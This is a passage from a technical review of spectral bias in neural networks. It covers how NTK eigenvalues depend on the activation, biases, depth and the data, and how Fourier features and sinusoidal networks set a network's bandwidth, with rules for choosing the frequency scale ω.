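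Trainable biases restore the missing modes, even when the biases are initialized to zero. In Kalvankar's kernel, they add exactly $1/(\pi^2k^2)$ to each odd mode $k \ge 3$ and nothing to even modes $k \ge 2$.

Basri and colleagues demonstrated the gap with a bias-free network of 2,000 hidden units and 51 samples of $\cos3\theta$. When they optimised only the output weights, the network fitted every sample, but its output fluctuated wildly between the sample points. Such a fit is possible because of aliasing. At 51 evenly spaced points, for example, $\cos3\theta$ has the same values as the even mode $\cos48\theta$. When they trained the input weights by gradient descent on odd modes, the error hardly changed in 1,800 iterations. Even a simple ReLU network can thus learn mode 4 but never mode 3, which breaks the rule that low frequencies are learned first.

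### Smooth and local activations

Smooth activations remove the corner from the kernel and make its spectrum fall faster. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications* (Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the known rates. The eigenvalues fall as a power of the frequency for activations with a kink, such as ReLU, and exponentially for infinitely smooth ones, such as tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU).

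If $\lambda_k=e^{-ck}$, the cutoff at time $t$ is $k=(\ln t)/c$, compared with $\sqrt t$ for $\lambda_k=1/k^2$. Doubling the bandwidth therefore requires squaring the training time under exponential decay, for example from 1,000 to a million, but only quadrupling it under $1/k^2$ decay.

Ghosh and colleagues use this strong preference for smooth functions to reconstruct correlation functions in physics from a symmetry condition, the function's behaviour near one endpoint and a single known value. Infinitely many functions meet these constraints, but small tanh and GELU networks found ones within a few per cent of the known answers. ReLU networks produced less smooth functions, which matched the answers less well.

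The exponential rate applies to high frequencies and may not appear in the range that matters in practice. Duraisamy's network also used tanh, yet its eigenvalues fell almost exactly as $1/k^2$. One possible reason is that a tanh unit with a large input weight is nearly a step function, so its smoothness affects only waves shorter than the width of the step's transition.

The size of the region in which a unit responds also affects how quickly the spectrum falls. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) studies the Hat activation, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and is zero everywhere else. Like ReLU, it has corners, but each unit responds only in a limited part of the input range.

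Their theory covers a network with a single input and $n$ evenly spaced units, in which only the output weights are trained. With ReLU, the largest eigenvalue is about $n^4$ times the smallest, so 100 units give a ratio on the order of 100 million. With Hat functions so narrow that each overlaps only its immediate neighbours, the ratio stays bounded as $n$ grows. As with the blur, a function that is narrow in space has a wide bandwidth, so the spectrum of these Hat functions is nearly flat up to frequencies comparable to $n$.

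Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment of Rahaman and colleagues with ten sine waves. After 80,000 epochs, the ReLU network still had a training loss of about $10^{-3}$. Hat networks reached $10^{-22}$ after 800 epochs and learned all the frequencies at similar speeds.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of the activation, because the Hat networks also started with larger weights and used different learning rates. Xu and colleagues had found that large starting weights alone can disrupt the usual order. A fairer comparison used a greyscale image, with the same starting distribution and initial learning rate for both activations. The ReLU network blurred the image, while the Hat network reproduced its fine detail.

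Removing the bias toward low frequencies also removes its protection against noise. Hong and colleagues added waves of different frequencies to a smooth two-dimensional target and measured the error against the clean target. With ReLU, high-frequency noise produced the same early dip in error that Rahaman and colleagues saw in their digit experiment. With a narrow Hat function, the error curves were almost the same for every noise frequency, so stopping early could not separate the noise from the target.

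### Depth and the size of the weights

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, show how far these choices can flatten the spectrum. Their inputs are lists of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. On these inputs, the counterpart of a Fourier mode is a product of some of the values, and the number of factors, called the degree, corresponds to frequency. A product of five values, for example, changes sign whenever any one of the five does.

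They proved that for a fully connected network of any depth, with any activation, the eigenvalues of the NTK never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. The same holds on the circle. There the kernel is a power series in $\cos\delta$, and none of its coefficients is negative because the same formula must give a valid kernel in every input dimension. The power $(\cos\delta)^j$ contains only the modes $j, j-2, j-4,\dots$, and the lower ones have the larger coefficients:

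$$(\cos\delta)^j = \frac{1}{2^j}\sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{j}{i}\cos\big((j-2i)\delta\big).$$

Such a network can never learn mode 6 faster than mode 4, but it could learn both at the same speed.

Yang and Salman found an almost completely flat spectrum in a 32-layer network with large weights, no biases and the activation erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh. All the odd degrees had equal eigenvalues, and the even ones had eigenvalue zero. This result is for the conjugate kernel, which describes the outputs of a random network and the training of its last layer alone, so it does not show that the network's NTK is flat.

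Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) explain this flattening in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*. If the weights are large, each layer makes the representations of two different inputs less similar. After many layers the representations have almost nothing in common, so the kernel no longer connects neighbouring inputs and cannot favour smooth functions. If the weights are too small, all inputs end up with similar representations, and the kernel smooths too much.

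Between these extremes, a moderate amount of depth can help a network learn higher frequencies. Yang and Salman calculated what share of the kernel's total variance belongs to each polynomial degree, for up to 128 hidden layers. The depth that maximises this share increases with the degree. When they trained ReLU networks on polynomials of different degrees, the best depth also increased with the degree, and adding layers beyond it raised the error. They describe the share of variance as only a rough guide to performance, and for the higher degrees the errors were large at every depth. Basri and colleagues found similar exponents for shallow and deep networks in their tests, which suggests that depth changes the relative sizes of the eigenvalues more than the rate at which they fall.

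### Input dimension and data density

Learning time grows faster with frequency on the sphere than on the circle because the exponent depends on the dimension of the space that contains the inputs. The exponent is 2 for a circle in the plane and 3 for an ordinary sphere. Basri and colleagues estimate from numerical calculations that it continues to rise by one with each added dimension. In ten dimensions, doubling the frequency would then multiply the learning time by about 1,000.

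When the number of inputs $d$ is very large, even a small increase in degree makes patterns much harder to learn. Yang and Salman proved that the eigenvalue for degree $k$ shrinks in proportion to $1/d^k$, while the number of independent patterns of that degree grows as $d^k/k!$. The result is nearly the same for inputs spread over the corners of a cube, over a sphere or in a Gaussian cloud. With 576 inputs, there are about 500 billion patterns of degree 5. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has about 15 million images, far too few to distinguish so many patterns.

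Real data rarely fill their input space in any of these ways. Basri and colleagues tested deep networks with the circle in a randomly oriented plane within a 30-dimensional space, and the exponent stayed close to 2. This follows from the rotation symmetry, since the kernel depends only on lengths and angles, which are the same however the plane is oriented. The exponent therefore depends on the dimension of the subspace that the data occupy, not on the number of input coordinates.

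Uneven data change the eigenfunctions as well as the eigenvalues. If the inputs have density $p(\theta)$ on the circle, where $p=1$ everywhere means an even spread, the kernel acts on a function $g$ as

$$(T_p\,g)(\theta) = \int_0^{2\pi}\kappa(\theta-\theta')\,g(\theta')\,p(\theta')\,\frac{d\theta'}{2\pi}.$$

The factor $p$ breaks the rotation symmetry, so the Fourier modes are no longer exact eigenfunctions. According to Kalvankar's summary, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) later found that the eigenfunctions can oscillate mainly in particular regions and that a network can learn fine detail sooner where the data are dense.

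The $1/k^2$ law gives a rough estimate of this effect. Where the data density $p$ is nearly constant, a wave of frequency $k$ has an effective eigenvalue of about $p/k^2$, so the local cutoff after training time $t$ is about $\sqrt{p\,t}$. A region with four times the sample density therefore has twice the bandwidth at the same point in training. A single cutoff frequency for the whole network is accurate only when the data are evenly spread.

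### Low frequencies or the main directions of the data

Combette and colleagues argue that spectral bias is a preference for the main directions of variation in the data, and that networks learn low frequencies first only when these are the main directions. They analyze networks with activations such as sine or tanh, taking the width to infinity and then the depth. The weights start at the critical point, the only setting of the weight and bias variances at which similarities between inputs persist through many layers.

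The NTK of such a network is a sum of contributions from its $L$ layers. At the critical point, the variance of the signal in layer $\ell$ falls as $1/\ell$, while the gradients from that layer to the output contribute a factor of about $\ell/L$. The factors of $\ell$ cancel, so each deep layer contributes in proportion to $\rho_\ell$, the correlation between the two inputs' representations in that layer. As depth increases, $\rho_\ell$ approaches a limit $\rho_\infty$, so the whole kernel becomes proportional to $\rho_\infty$.

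For inputs of moderate size, $\rho_\infty$ stays close to the cosine of the angle between the original inputs. The leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix then capture the main patterns of variation across the dataset, much as principal component analysis does. In sine and tanh networks with 128 layers of 256 units, the kernel at the start of training closely matched the predicted multiple of the output correlations. These networks used orthogonal initial weight matrices, which preserve lengths and angles. Independent Gaussian weights gave much noisier results.

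To show that the preferred frequency need not be low, Combette and colleagues encode a single number $x$ as many random sine features, $\sin(wx+b)$. The frequencies $w$ come from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the phases $b$ are uniformly random. Averaging over the phases leaves only the distance $\Delta=x-x'$, and averaging over the frequencies gives the similarity

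$$\rho_0(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(w\Delta)\big] = e^{-\sigma^2\Delta^2/2}\cos(\mu\Delta).$$

A wave of angular frequency $\omega$ in $x$ then has an eigenvalue

$$\lambda(\omega)\propto e^{-(\omega-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}+e^{-(\omega+\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\mu=0$, this is a low-pass filter. With $\mu=20$ and $\sigma=4$, it is a band-pass filter, which favours a middle range of frequencies. The network then learns frequency 20 about 23 times as fast as frequencies 10 and 30, and about 134,000 times as fast as a constant. If $\mu$ is nonzero but smaller than $\sigma$, the two bell curves merge into a single peak at zero, and the network still learns low frequencies first. These speeds are calculated from the kernel, not measured in training, and the theory behind them does not cover ReLU.

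The result is compatible with Yang and Salman's theorem because the theorem concerns frequency in the network's input vectors, while the example concerns frequency in $x$ before the encoding. The sine layer changes how the two are related, and choosing its frequencies is one way to design a network's bandwidth.

The data do not account for the whole bias, though. For points on the circle, the similarity of the inputs is $\cos\delta$, which contains only mode 1, so a kernel equal to it could never learn any other mode. The network's nonlinearity has to supply the rest of the spectrum, and the power-series argument shows that the eigenvalues never increase with frequency within the even modes or within the odd modes.

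For fully connected networks with a fixed kernel, the preference for functions that vary slowly with the angle between input vectors is largely a property of the network, although leaving out biases can remove some modes and large weights can flatten the spectrum. Whether the network also prefers low frequencies in position or time depends on how the inputs encode those quantities and on where the data lie. The early experiments by Rahaman and by Xu used position directly as the input, so functions that varied slowly with the input also varied slowly with position.

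## Networks whose kernel bandwidth can be chosen

A ReLU coordinate network gains bandwidth so slowly that its copy of a photograph is usually still blurred when training stops. Two designs avoid this by setting the network's frequency range before training. Fourier features encode a position as a list of sine and cosine values, which an ordinary network takes as input. Sinusoidal networks use the sine as their activation function.

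### The kernel of a network with Fourier features

Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, encode a position $v$ as

$$\gamma(v) = \big[a_1\cos(2\pi b_1\!\cdot v),\; a_1\sin(2\pi b_1\!\cdot v),\;\dots,\; a_m\cos(2\pi b_m\!\cdot v),\; a_m\sin(2\pi b_m\!\cdot v)\big].$$

The frequencies $b_j$, in cycles per unit length, and the amplitudes $a_j$ are chosen before training and stay fixed. Since $\cos\alpha\cos\beta+\sin\alpha\sin\beta=\cos(\alpha-\beta)$, the inner product of two encoded positions is

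$$\gamma(v)\cdot\gamma(v') = \sum_{j=1}^m a_j^2\cos\big(2\pi b_j\cdot(v-v')\big) = h(v-v').$$

Setting $v=v'$ shows that all encoded positions have the same length, so they lie on a sphere. On a sphere, the NTK of a fully connected network depends only on the inner product of its inputs. If $\kappa$ is this function, the kernel of the whole network is $\kappa\big(h(v-v')\big)$, which depends only on the displacement between the two positions.

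A ReLU network that receives the raw coordinates does not have this property, because its kernel depends on the lengths of the position vectors and the angle between them. The kernel therefore stays the same when the picture rotates about the origin but changes when the picture shifts. Tancik and colleagues tested this in one dimension with a bell-shaped target, which a plain network fitted well when it was centred on the origin but poorly when it was shifted. A network that first wrapped the interval once around a circle fitted the bell equally well wherever it was centred.

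Shift-invariance also makes the trained network a reconstruction filter, the device that turns a list of samples back into a continuous signal. The kernel regression formula becomes

$$f(v) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\kappa\big(h(v-v_i)\big), \qquad w = K^{-1}y,$$

so the network in effect places a copy of the same curve at every sample, scales each copy and adds them up. For $n$ evenly spaced samples on a circle, the result is easy to compute. Let $\lambda_k$ be the kernel's eigenvalue at frequency $k$. If the labels come from a wave of frequency $k$ below the Nyquist frequency, the share of its amplitude that the fully trained network puts at the correct frequency is

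$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_{j}\lambda_{k+jn}},$$

where $j$ runs over all integers. The denominator covers every frequency that matches $k$ at the samples. With $\lambda_k=1/k^2$, 20 samples and $k=5$, the formula gives the 0.81 of the triangle wave. A good reconstruction filter has large eigenvalues below the Nyquist frequency, so that learning is fast, and small ones above it, so that little of the amplitude goes to the wrong frequencies.

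### How a short list of frequencies covers a whole band

If only a linear output layer follows the encoding, the network can learn only the frequencies in the encoding. *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks* (Wang, Wang and Perdikaris, 2020) solves the case of a single frequency on the interval from 0 to 1, where the kernel is $\cos\big(b(x-x')\big)$. This kernel has only two nonzero eigenvalues, $\tfrac12\big(1\pm\tfrac{\sin b}{b}\big)$, and both eigenfunctions are waves of angular frequency $b$.

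Hidden layers fill the gaps between the listed frequencies. The function $\kappa$ is a power series with no negative coefficients, and its powers multiply cosines. The product of two cosines contains the sum and difference of their frequencies, so features at 3 and 10 cycles also give the kernel some strength at 7 and 13. Tancik and colleagues found that this spreading increases with depth and that deeper networks needed fewer features to fit images.

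Hidden ReLU layers also preserve the slow decline of the eigenvalues at high frequencies. Suppose the encoding has very many features with equal amplitudes, and their frequencies are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The normalised inner product of two encoded positions a distance $r$ apart is then $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2r^2}$, and the angle between them is about $2\pi\sigma r$ when $r$ is small. The corner in the ReLU kernel at angle zero therefore becomes a corner at distance zero, steeper by a factor of $\sigma$. For one hidden layer, the eigenvalues at frequencies $k$ far above $\sigma$ are about $\sigma/(\pi^2k^2)$. With $\sigma=10$, the network learns those frequencies ten times as fast as it would with the interval wrapped once around the circle, but the learning time still grows as $k^2$.

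### One-dimensional tests of the prediction

Tancik and colleagues compared the kernel's predictions with trained ReLU networks that had four layers of 1,024 units. The target was a random signal whose amplitudes fell in inverse proportion to frequency. They trained the networks on 32 evenly spaced points, one in eight of those available, and tested them on the rest. The encoding contained each whole frequency $j$ up to 16 with amplitude $a_j=1/j^p$, so a smaller $p$ gave a wider band.

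The formula for training with a fixed kernel accurately predicted how changing $p$ affected training and test error. The error at each frequency fell roughly exponentially. Networks with a narrow band learned low frequencies quickly and made almost no progress on high ones, while networks with a wide band learned all frequencies. Training error fell steadily as the band widened, but test error was lowest at $p=1$ and rose for wider bands. A follow-up used the same formula to choose the amplitudes $a_j$ by minimising the predicted error on sample signals. Trained networks did as well with these amplitudes as with the best power law. These results are strong evidence for the fixed-kernel account, but the tests used very wide networks, few samples and gradient descent with a small learning rate, which are the conditions the theory requires.

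Listing every frequency becomes impractical in two or three dimensions, because the number of frequencies grows exponentially with the dimension. Tancik and colleagues therefore tested whether a few random frequencies would be enough. For signals with 1,024 training points, they drew only 16 frequencies from each of four types of distribution (Gaussian, Laplacian, uniform, and uniform on a logarithmic scale). When they plotted test error against the standard deviation of the sampled frequencies, all four distributions followed the same curve. The error was high when the standard deviation was very small or very large, and the best sparse encodings performed as well as a dense one. The shape of the distribution probably mattered so little because the hidden layers spread the frequencies. Only the standard deviation, $\sigma$, therefore needs tuning.

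### Results on images

For images, Tancik and colleagues used smaller networks, with four layers of 256 units, and trained them for 2,000 steps of Adam. Each network learned one image of 512 by 512 pixels from a quarter of its pixels and was tested on another quarter. Scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, averaged over 16 images. An increase of 6 decibels means about half the typical error per pixel.

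| Encoding of the coordinates | Photographs | Images of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.32 dB | 18.40 dB |
| One wave per axis | 21.71 dB | 20.48 dB |
| Several frequencies along each axis | 24.95 dB | 27.57 dB |
| Random Gaussian frequencies | 25.57 dB | 30.47 dB |

Gaussian features roughly halved the typical error on photographs and reduced it by about three quarters on text, which has sharper edges. The best $\sigma$, chosen on a separate set of 16 images, was 10 cycles per image width for photographs and 14 for text. Frequencies restricted to the axes did less well because they handle tilted patterns poorly. In a test on waves at different angles, their accuracy dropped when the waves did not line up with an axis, while Gaussian features worked about equally well at every angle.

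In some applications, the data are indirect measurements of the function rather than its values at given points. A magnetic resonance scanner, for instance, measures Fourier coefficients of the scanned volume. If a matrix $A$ turns the network's outputs into the measured quantities, $KA^\top A$ replaces $K$ in the decay formula. The network gets no training signal at the frequencies the scanner skips, so its kernel determines how it fills them in. When Tancik and colleagues trained networks on about 13% of the coefficients of three-dimensional brain scans, Gaussian features raised the score from 26.14 to 34.51 dB.

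A larger $\sigma$ can reverse the usual order of learning. Wang and colleagues trained small tanh networks on 100 samples of $\sin(2\pi x)+\sin(20\pi x)$. The network learned the slow wave first with $\sigma=1$ and the fast one first with $\sigma=10$. They conclude that networks are biased towards the leading eigenvectors of their kernel, whatever the frequency. With infinitely many zero-mean Gaussian features, the kernel would still be strongest at low frequencies, so the reversal probably depended on the particular frequencies drawn. With $\sigma=10$ the weights also moved much less and the kernel's eigenvalues hardly changed. A bandwidth that suits the target can therefore make the fixed-kernel description more accurate.

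Some targets need two separate bands. Wang and colleagues trained networks to solve a differential equation whose solution is $\sin(2\pi x)+0.1\sin(50\pi x)$. An ordinary tanh network failed even after ten million steps. A smaller network with two encodings, one with $\sigma=1$ and one with $\sigma=10$, came within 0.14% of the solution after 40,000 steps.

### The spread of the eigenvalues

A more recent analysis explains why encodings speed up training in terms of the similarity between training points. Ou and Zhuang (2025), in *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations*, study the variance of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues, which is large when a few patterns learn much faster than the rest. If all $n$ diagonal entries of the kernel matrix $H$ are equal, this variance is

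$$v_\lambda = \frac1n\sum_{i\neq j}H_{ij}^2.$$

The eigenvalues are therefore unequal only because of the similarity between different points. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Ou and Zhuang split each term of the sum into the similarity of the two inputs, the overlap between the sets of hidden units they activate, and an overall scale. They proved that, for points on a grid, random Fourier features with a large enough bandwidth reduce the average similarity of the inputs, and that increasing the bandwidth reduces it further.

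In an experiment with 200 sample points from two-dimensional images, Fourier features reduced the average similarity between all pairs of inputs from about 0.74 to 0.01. The variance of the eigenvalues fell from 0.29 to 0.00029, and the score after 1,000 passes through the data rose from 22.77 to 33.22 dB.

The raw variance is a poor guide by itself, because multiplying the whole kernel by a constant changes the variance but not the relative speeds of learning. Such scaling does not change the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. The reported values imply that Fourier features lowered this ratio from about 12 to 0.75. The largest possible ratio for 200 points is about 14, at which the network could learn only one pattern. Normalising the hidden layer instead of encoding the coordinates cut the variance by a factor of almost 400, but it left the ratio at 12 and improved the score by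 less than 1 dB. The ratio does not fully explain the score, since normalising a network that already had Fourier features added almost 5 dB without lowering the ratio.

A network whose kernel eigenvalues are all equal fits the labels with narrow spikes, so equal eigenvalues are also the wrong goal for predicting new points. Ou and Zhuang show how to speed up fitting but not how far to widen the band.

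### The kernel of a sinusoidal network

In a sinusoidal network, the first layer produces the waves and can change them during training. de Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter (2022), in *Simple Initialization and Parametrization of Sinusoidal Networks via Their Kernel Bandwidth*, derived its kernel for one very wide hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\sin\big(\omega(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)+c,$$

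with all weights and biases drawn from a standard bell curve. The output weights $v_i$ contribute the average product of two sines to the kernel. That product is half the difference of two cosines:

$$\sin\alpha\sin\beta = \tfrac12\cos(\alpha-\beta)-\tfrac12\cos(\alpha+\beta).$$

In $\alpha-\beta$ the bias cancels, leaving $\omega\,w\cdot(x-x')$. Averaging over the random weights gives $\mathbb{E}\cos\big(\omega\,w\cdot(x-x')\big)=e^{-\omega^2r^2/2}$, where $r$ is the distance between the inputs. In $\alpha+\beta$ the bias appears twice, which multiplies the average by $e^{-2\omega^2}$. This factor is already below 0.0004 at $\omega=2$, so the second term is negligible. The input weights and biases contribute the average product of two cosines, which yields the same Gaussian multiplied by $\omega^2(1+x\cdot x')$. Together with the output bias, this gives

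$$K(x,x') \approx \tfrac12\Big[1+\omega^2\,(1+x\cdot x')\Big]\,e^{-\omega^2r^2/2}+1.$$

The published formula has an extra term $\omega^2(1+x\cdot x')$ outside the Gaussian. This term seems to be a mistake, because it comes from adding the output bias's contribution to the average for the derivative, where it does not belong. Without it, the kernel's peak at the origin is about $\omega^2/2$, which matches the value de Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter report from their plots.

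The factor $1+x\cdot x'$ makes the kernel only approximately Gaussian and shift-invariant. For inputs between $-1$ and $1$, the kernel's peak is about twice as high at the ends of the interval as in the middle, so the network learns somewhat faster near the ends. The factor has little effect on the bandwidth, because the Gaussian is close to zero once $r$ is a few times $1/\omega$, and $x\cdot x'$ barely changes over that distance. The approximation therefore improves as $\omega$ grows.

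### A firmer cutoff

The Fourier transform of the Gaussian factor gives the eigenvalues. For densely sampled inputs in one dimension, and with $k$ now the angular frequency in radians per unit length,

$$\lambda(k)\propto e^{-k^2/2\omega^2}.$$

If time is measured so that the fastest mode has rate 1, the network has learned a fraction $1-\exp\big(-t\,e^{-k^2/2\omega^2}\big)$ of mode $k$ by time $t$. The cutoff, where this fraction is 63%, lies where $t\,e^{-k^2/2\omega^2}=1$, so

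$$k_{\text{cut}}=\omega\sqrt{2\ln t}.$$

| Training time | Cutoff with $\lambda_k=1/k^2$ (ReLU) | Cutoff of the sinusoidal network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | $3.0\,\omega$ |
| 10,000 | 100 | $4.3\,\omega$ |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $5.3\,\omega$ |

Between $t=100$ and $t=10{,}000$, the ReLU network's bandwidth grows tenfold, while the sinusoidal network's grows by only 41%. The sinusoidal network's bandwidth would not reach twice its $t=100$ value until $t=100$ million. Its cutoff is also much sharper. At $t=10{,}000$ and a frequency 20% above the cutoff, the sinusoidal network has learned less than 2% of the wave, while the ReLU network has learned about half. As long as the kernel stays fixed, $\omega$ therefore almost completely determines what the sinusoidal network can learn, and extra training barely makes up for an $\omega$ that is too small.

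### SIREN's sinc kernel

The eigenvalues of the sinusoidal kernel have the same shape as the distribution of the first layer's frequencies, because the kernel is essentially an average of cosines over that distribution. SIREN draws its weights uniformly between $-c$ and $c$ instead of from a bell curve. *Spectral Gating via Damped Oscillations*, a 2026 paper on adaptive coordinate networks, and the earlier derivation by de Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter both arrive at the average

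$$\mathbb{E}\cos(\omega w r) = \frac{1}{2c}\int_{-c}^{c}\cos(\omega w r)\,dw = \frac{\sin(c\,\omega r)}{c\,\omega r},$$

which is the sinc function. Its Fourier transform is a box, constant up to the angular frequency $c\,\omega$ and zero above it. A SIREN with one hidden layer is thus close to an ideal low-pass filter. It learns all the frequencies inside the band at about the same speed and, with a fixed kernel, practically none outside it. The factor $1+x\cdot x'$ and the ends of the interval blur the edge slightly.

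In several dimensions, the kernel is a product of one sinc for each coordinate. Each additional hidden layer multiplies the sinc by another roughly Gaussian factor, so the kernel approaches a Gaussian. In plots by de Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter, the kernels of the simpler sinusoidal networks also looked Gaussian for up to about ten layers, with a width set mainly by $\omega$. But these plots cannot show how quickly the smallest eigenvalues fall. Deeper layers add powers of the Gaussian to the kernel, and the $m$-th power has $\sqrt m$ times the bandwidth.

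Computed kernels of standard SIRENs support the low-pass picture. *Target noise* (2026) shows that the eigenvalues of a SIREN's kernel fall rapidly, and that the Fourier transforms of successive eigenvectors form rings of increasing radius, so later eigenvectors have higher frequencies in all directions. *FiRe* (2026) summarises the spectrum by its effective rank, roughly the number of eigenvectors with substantial eigenvalues. With 2,048 samples and $\omega=30$, the effective rank is about 100 for SIREN and about 330 for FINER, a variant whose sine oscillates faster for larger inputs.

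### Bandwidth set too low or too high

Choosing a bandwidth means trading off learning speed against accuracy between the samples. For example, a wave with 5 cycles is sampled at 20 evenly spaced points, so the Nyquist frequency is 10 cycles. The kernel's eigenvalues are proportional to $e^{-k^2/2s^2}$, where the frequency $k$ and the bandwidth $s$ are in cycles. Time is again in units set by the fastest pattern.

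| Kernel bandwidth $s$ | Time to fit 99% of the labels | Share of the amplitude at the correct frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 million | over 99% |
| 2 | 105 | over 99% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 98% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 70% |
| 20 | 4.6 | 39% |

With $s=1$ the network underfits because it would need an unrealistically long training time to reproduce the wave correctly. With $s=20$ it fits the labels almost immediately but overfits, since most of the amplitude goes to faster waves that happen to match the samples. In this example, raising the bandwidth above half the Nyquist frequency shortens training only slightly and quickly makes the result worse.

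Trained networks fail in both ways too. In tests by Tancik and colleagues, photographs came out too smooth when $\sigma$ was small and noisy when it was large. Wang and colleagues trained a network with $\sigma=10$ on only 20 points from the low-frequency function $\sin(\pi x)+\sin(2\pi x)$. The network fitted every point but oscillated rapidly between them, which can't be detected from the training error.

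### Setting ω from the sampling rate

SIREN usually uses $\omega=30$ (*Implicit Neural Representations*, 2026). This value is still used for very different signals, such as ultrasonic waves in an aluminium plate (*Physics-Informed Sinusoidal Representation Networks for Damage Identification*, 2026). De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter instead propose setting $\omega$ to about an eighth of the Nyquist frequency, measured in cycles across the whole signal. They took the factor from networks fitted to an image made of two waves, then compared the rule with the best values found by search.

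An image 512 pixels wide has a Nyquist frequency of 256, so the rule gives 32, which was also the best value found. For two audio recordings, the rule gives about 18,750 and 31,250, and the best values were 15,000 and 32,000.

Next, they withheld every other sample in a checkerboard pattern, trained on the rest, and searched for the $\omega$ with the lowest error on the withheld points.

| Signal | Best $\omega$ with all points | Best $\omega$ with half the points |
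|---|---|---|
| Image | 32 | 16 |
| Audio, music by Bach | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| Audio, a voice counting | 32,000 | 16,000 |

On the image, a network with a larger $\omega$ reached the same training error as the tuned network but added high-frequency noise, which was easy to see in the sky.

The audio results fit the theory well, since dropping every other sample halves the Nyquist frequency. The image result is less clear, because a checkerboard still determines horizontal and vertical waves up to the original limit and loses only diagonal ones. Sampling theory alone would therefore predict a smaller reduction. The two columns also measure different things, since the search with all points optimized the fit to the training data, while the search with half the points optimized the prediction of the other half. Two video tests are less directly comparable because they used a separate $\omega$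 for each axis.

The rule also helps when the data are scattered. de Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter trained a network on 5,000 random points from a simulated fluid flow in two spatial dimensions and time. This is about 17 samples per dimension, with a Nyquist frequency of about 8.5, so the rule gives an average $\omega$ near 1. The best values they found ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 across the three axes. If the signal's highest frequency is known to be below the Nyquist frequency, they recommend tuning $\omega$ to the signal instead.

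The factor of one eighth depends on how the other layers are initialised. Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik (2025), in *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network*, found that with SIREN's original initial weights, the untrained network's output spectrum widens with depth and extends well beyond $\omega$. They propose halving the variance of the initial weights in the later layers, which keeps most of the output's energy below $\omega$ in networks of 4 to 32 layers, and they recommend setting $\omega$ to the Nyquist frequency itself. The two rules are compatible because when the later layers add fewer high frequencies, the first layer must supply more of them.

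The kernel with one hidden layer cannot explain why an eighth works. The 512-pixel image, with coordinates from $-1$ to $1$, has a Nyquist frequency of about 804 radians per unit length, 25 times the recommended $\omega$ of 32. At that frequency, the Gaussian eigenvalue is about $10^{-137}$ times the largest one. Even at $t=10{,}000$, the cutoff of $4.3\,\omega$ is only 44 cycles across the image, far below the Nyquist limit of 256. The Fourier features that worked best on photographs also had a standard deviation of only 10 cycles per image width. In the sinusoidal network, the rest of the bandwidth must come from the deeper layers and from weights that change during training.

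## How growing input weights widen the bandwidth

A unit in the first layer of a sinusoidal network computes $\sin\big(\omega(w\cdot x+b)\big)$. Its frequency is the product of the fixed $\omega$ and the trainable weight $w$. If every weight and bias in the layer grows by a factor $g$, the effect is the same as multiplying $\omega$ by $g$. Training can therefore widen the band that $\omega$ set at the start.

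With one input dimension and one very wide hidden layer, uniform growth changes the Gaussian eigenvalues to

$$\lambda_g(k)\propto\frac1g\,e^{-k^2/2g^2\omega^2}.$$

The factor $1/g$ appears because the kernel becomes narrower in space while its height stays about the same. If the weights grow by 50%, the network learns a wave at four times the original bandwidth, $k=4\omega$, about 57 times as fast as before, and it learns the lowest frequencies two-thirds as fast. A moderate change in the weights can thus make a blocked frequency learnable.

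### Two waves and three levels of loss

de Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter tested the low-pass picture in 2022 on an image made of two waves at right angles,

$$f(x,y)=\cos(128\pi x)+\cos(32\pi y).$$

With coordinates from $-1$ to $1$, the image has 128 cycles from left to right and 32 from top to bottom. A true low-pass filter with a cutoff below 32 cycles removes both waves, giving a mean squared error of 1. If the cutoff is between 32 and 128 cycles, only the slower wave passes and the error is 0.5. If the cutoff is above 128 cycles, both waves pass and the error is zero.

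Sinusoidal networks trained on this image with different values of $\omega$ had losses close to the filter's three levels, and the losses fell in steps as $\omega$ increased. The networks needed an $\omega$ of about 4 for the 32-cycle wave and about 16 for the 128-cycle wave. The tuning rule of setting $\omega$ to one eighth of the number of cycles comes from these results.

Some networks dropped from one level to the next during training, which requires the filter's cutoff to rise. A fixed kernel could explain these drops, since its cutoff rises slowly with training time, but De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter attribute them to the first-layer weights, which grew during training. Larger weights have the same effect as a larger $\omega$, so on their account the filter widened until it let the next wave through.

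The steps are good evidence that these networks learn in bands. They are weaker evidence about the kernel, because the published comparison rescales $\omega$ to match the filter's cutoff. This rescaling can always place one of the two steps correctly, so only the ratio between them tests the kernel. The faster wave has four times the frequency of the slower one, and the networks needed four times the $\omega$ to learn it, as the kernel predicts.

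But other explanations predict the same ratio. Apart from the bias, the position $x$ enters the network only through the product $\omega x$. A network with four times the $\omega$ therefore responds to a wave of four times the frequency much as the original network responds to the original wave. This holds at any depth, whether or not the weights change during training, though the edges of the image and the spacing of the pixels make the equivalence slightly inexact. So testing whether the initial kernel explains the result requires looking at the absolute scale.

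### The predicted cutoff is far too low

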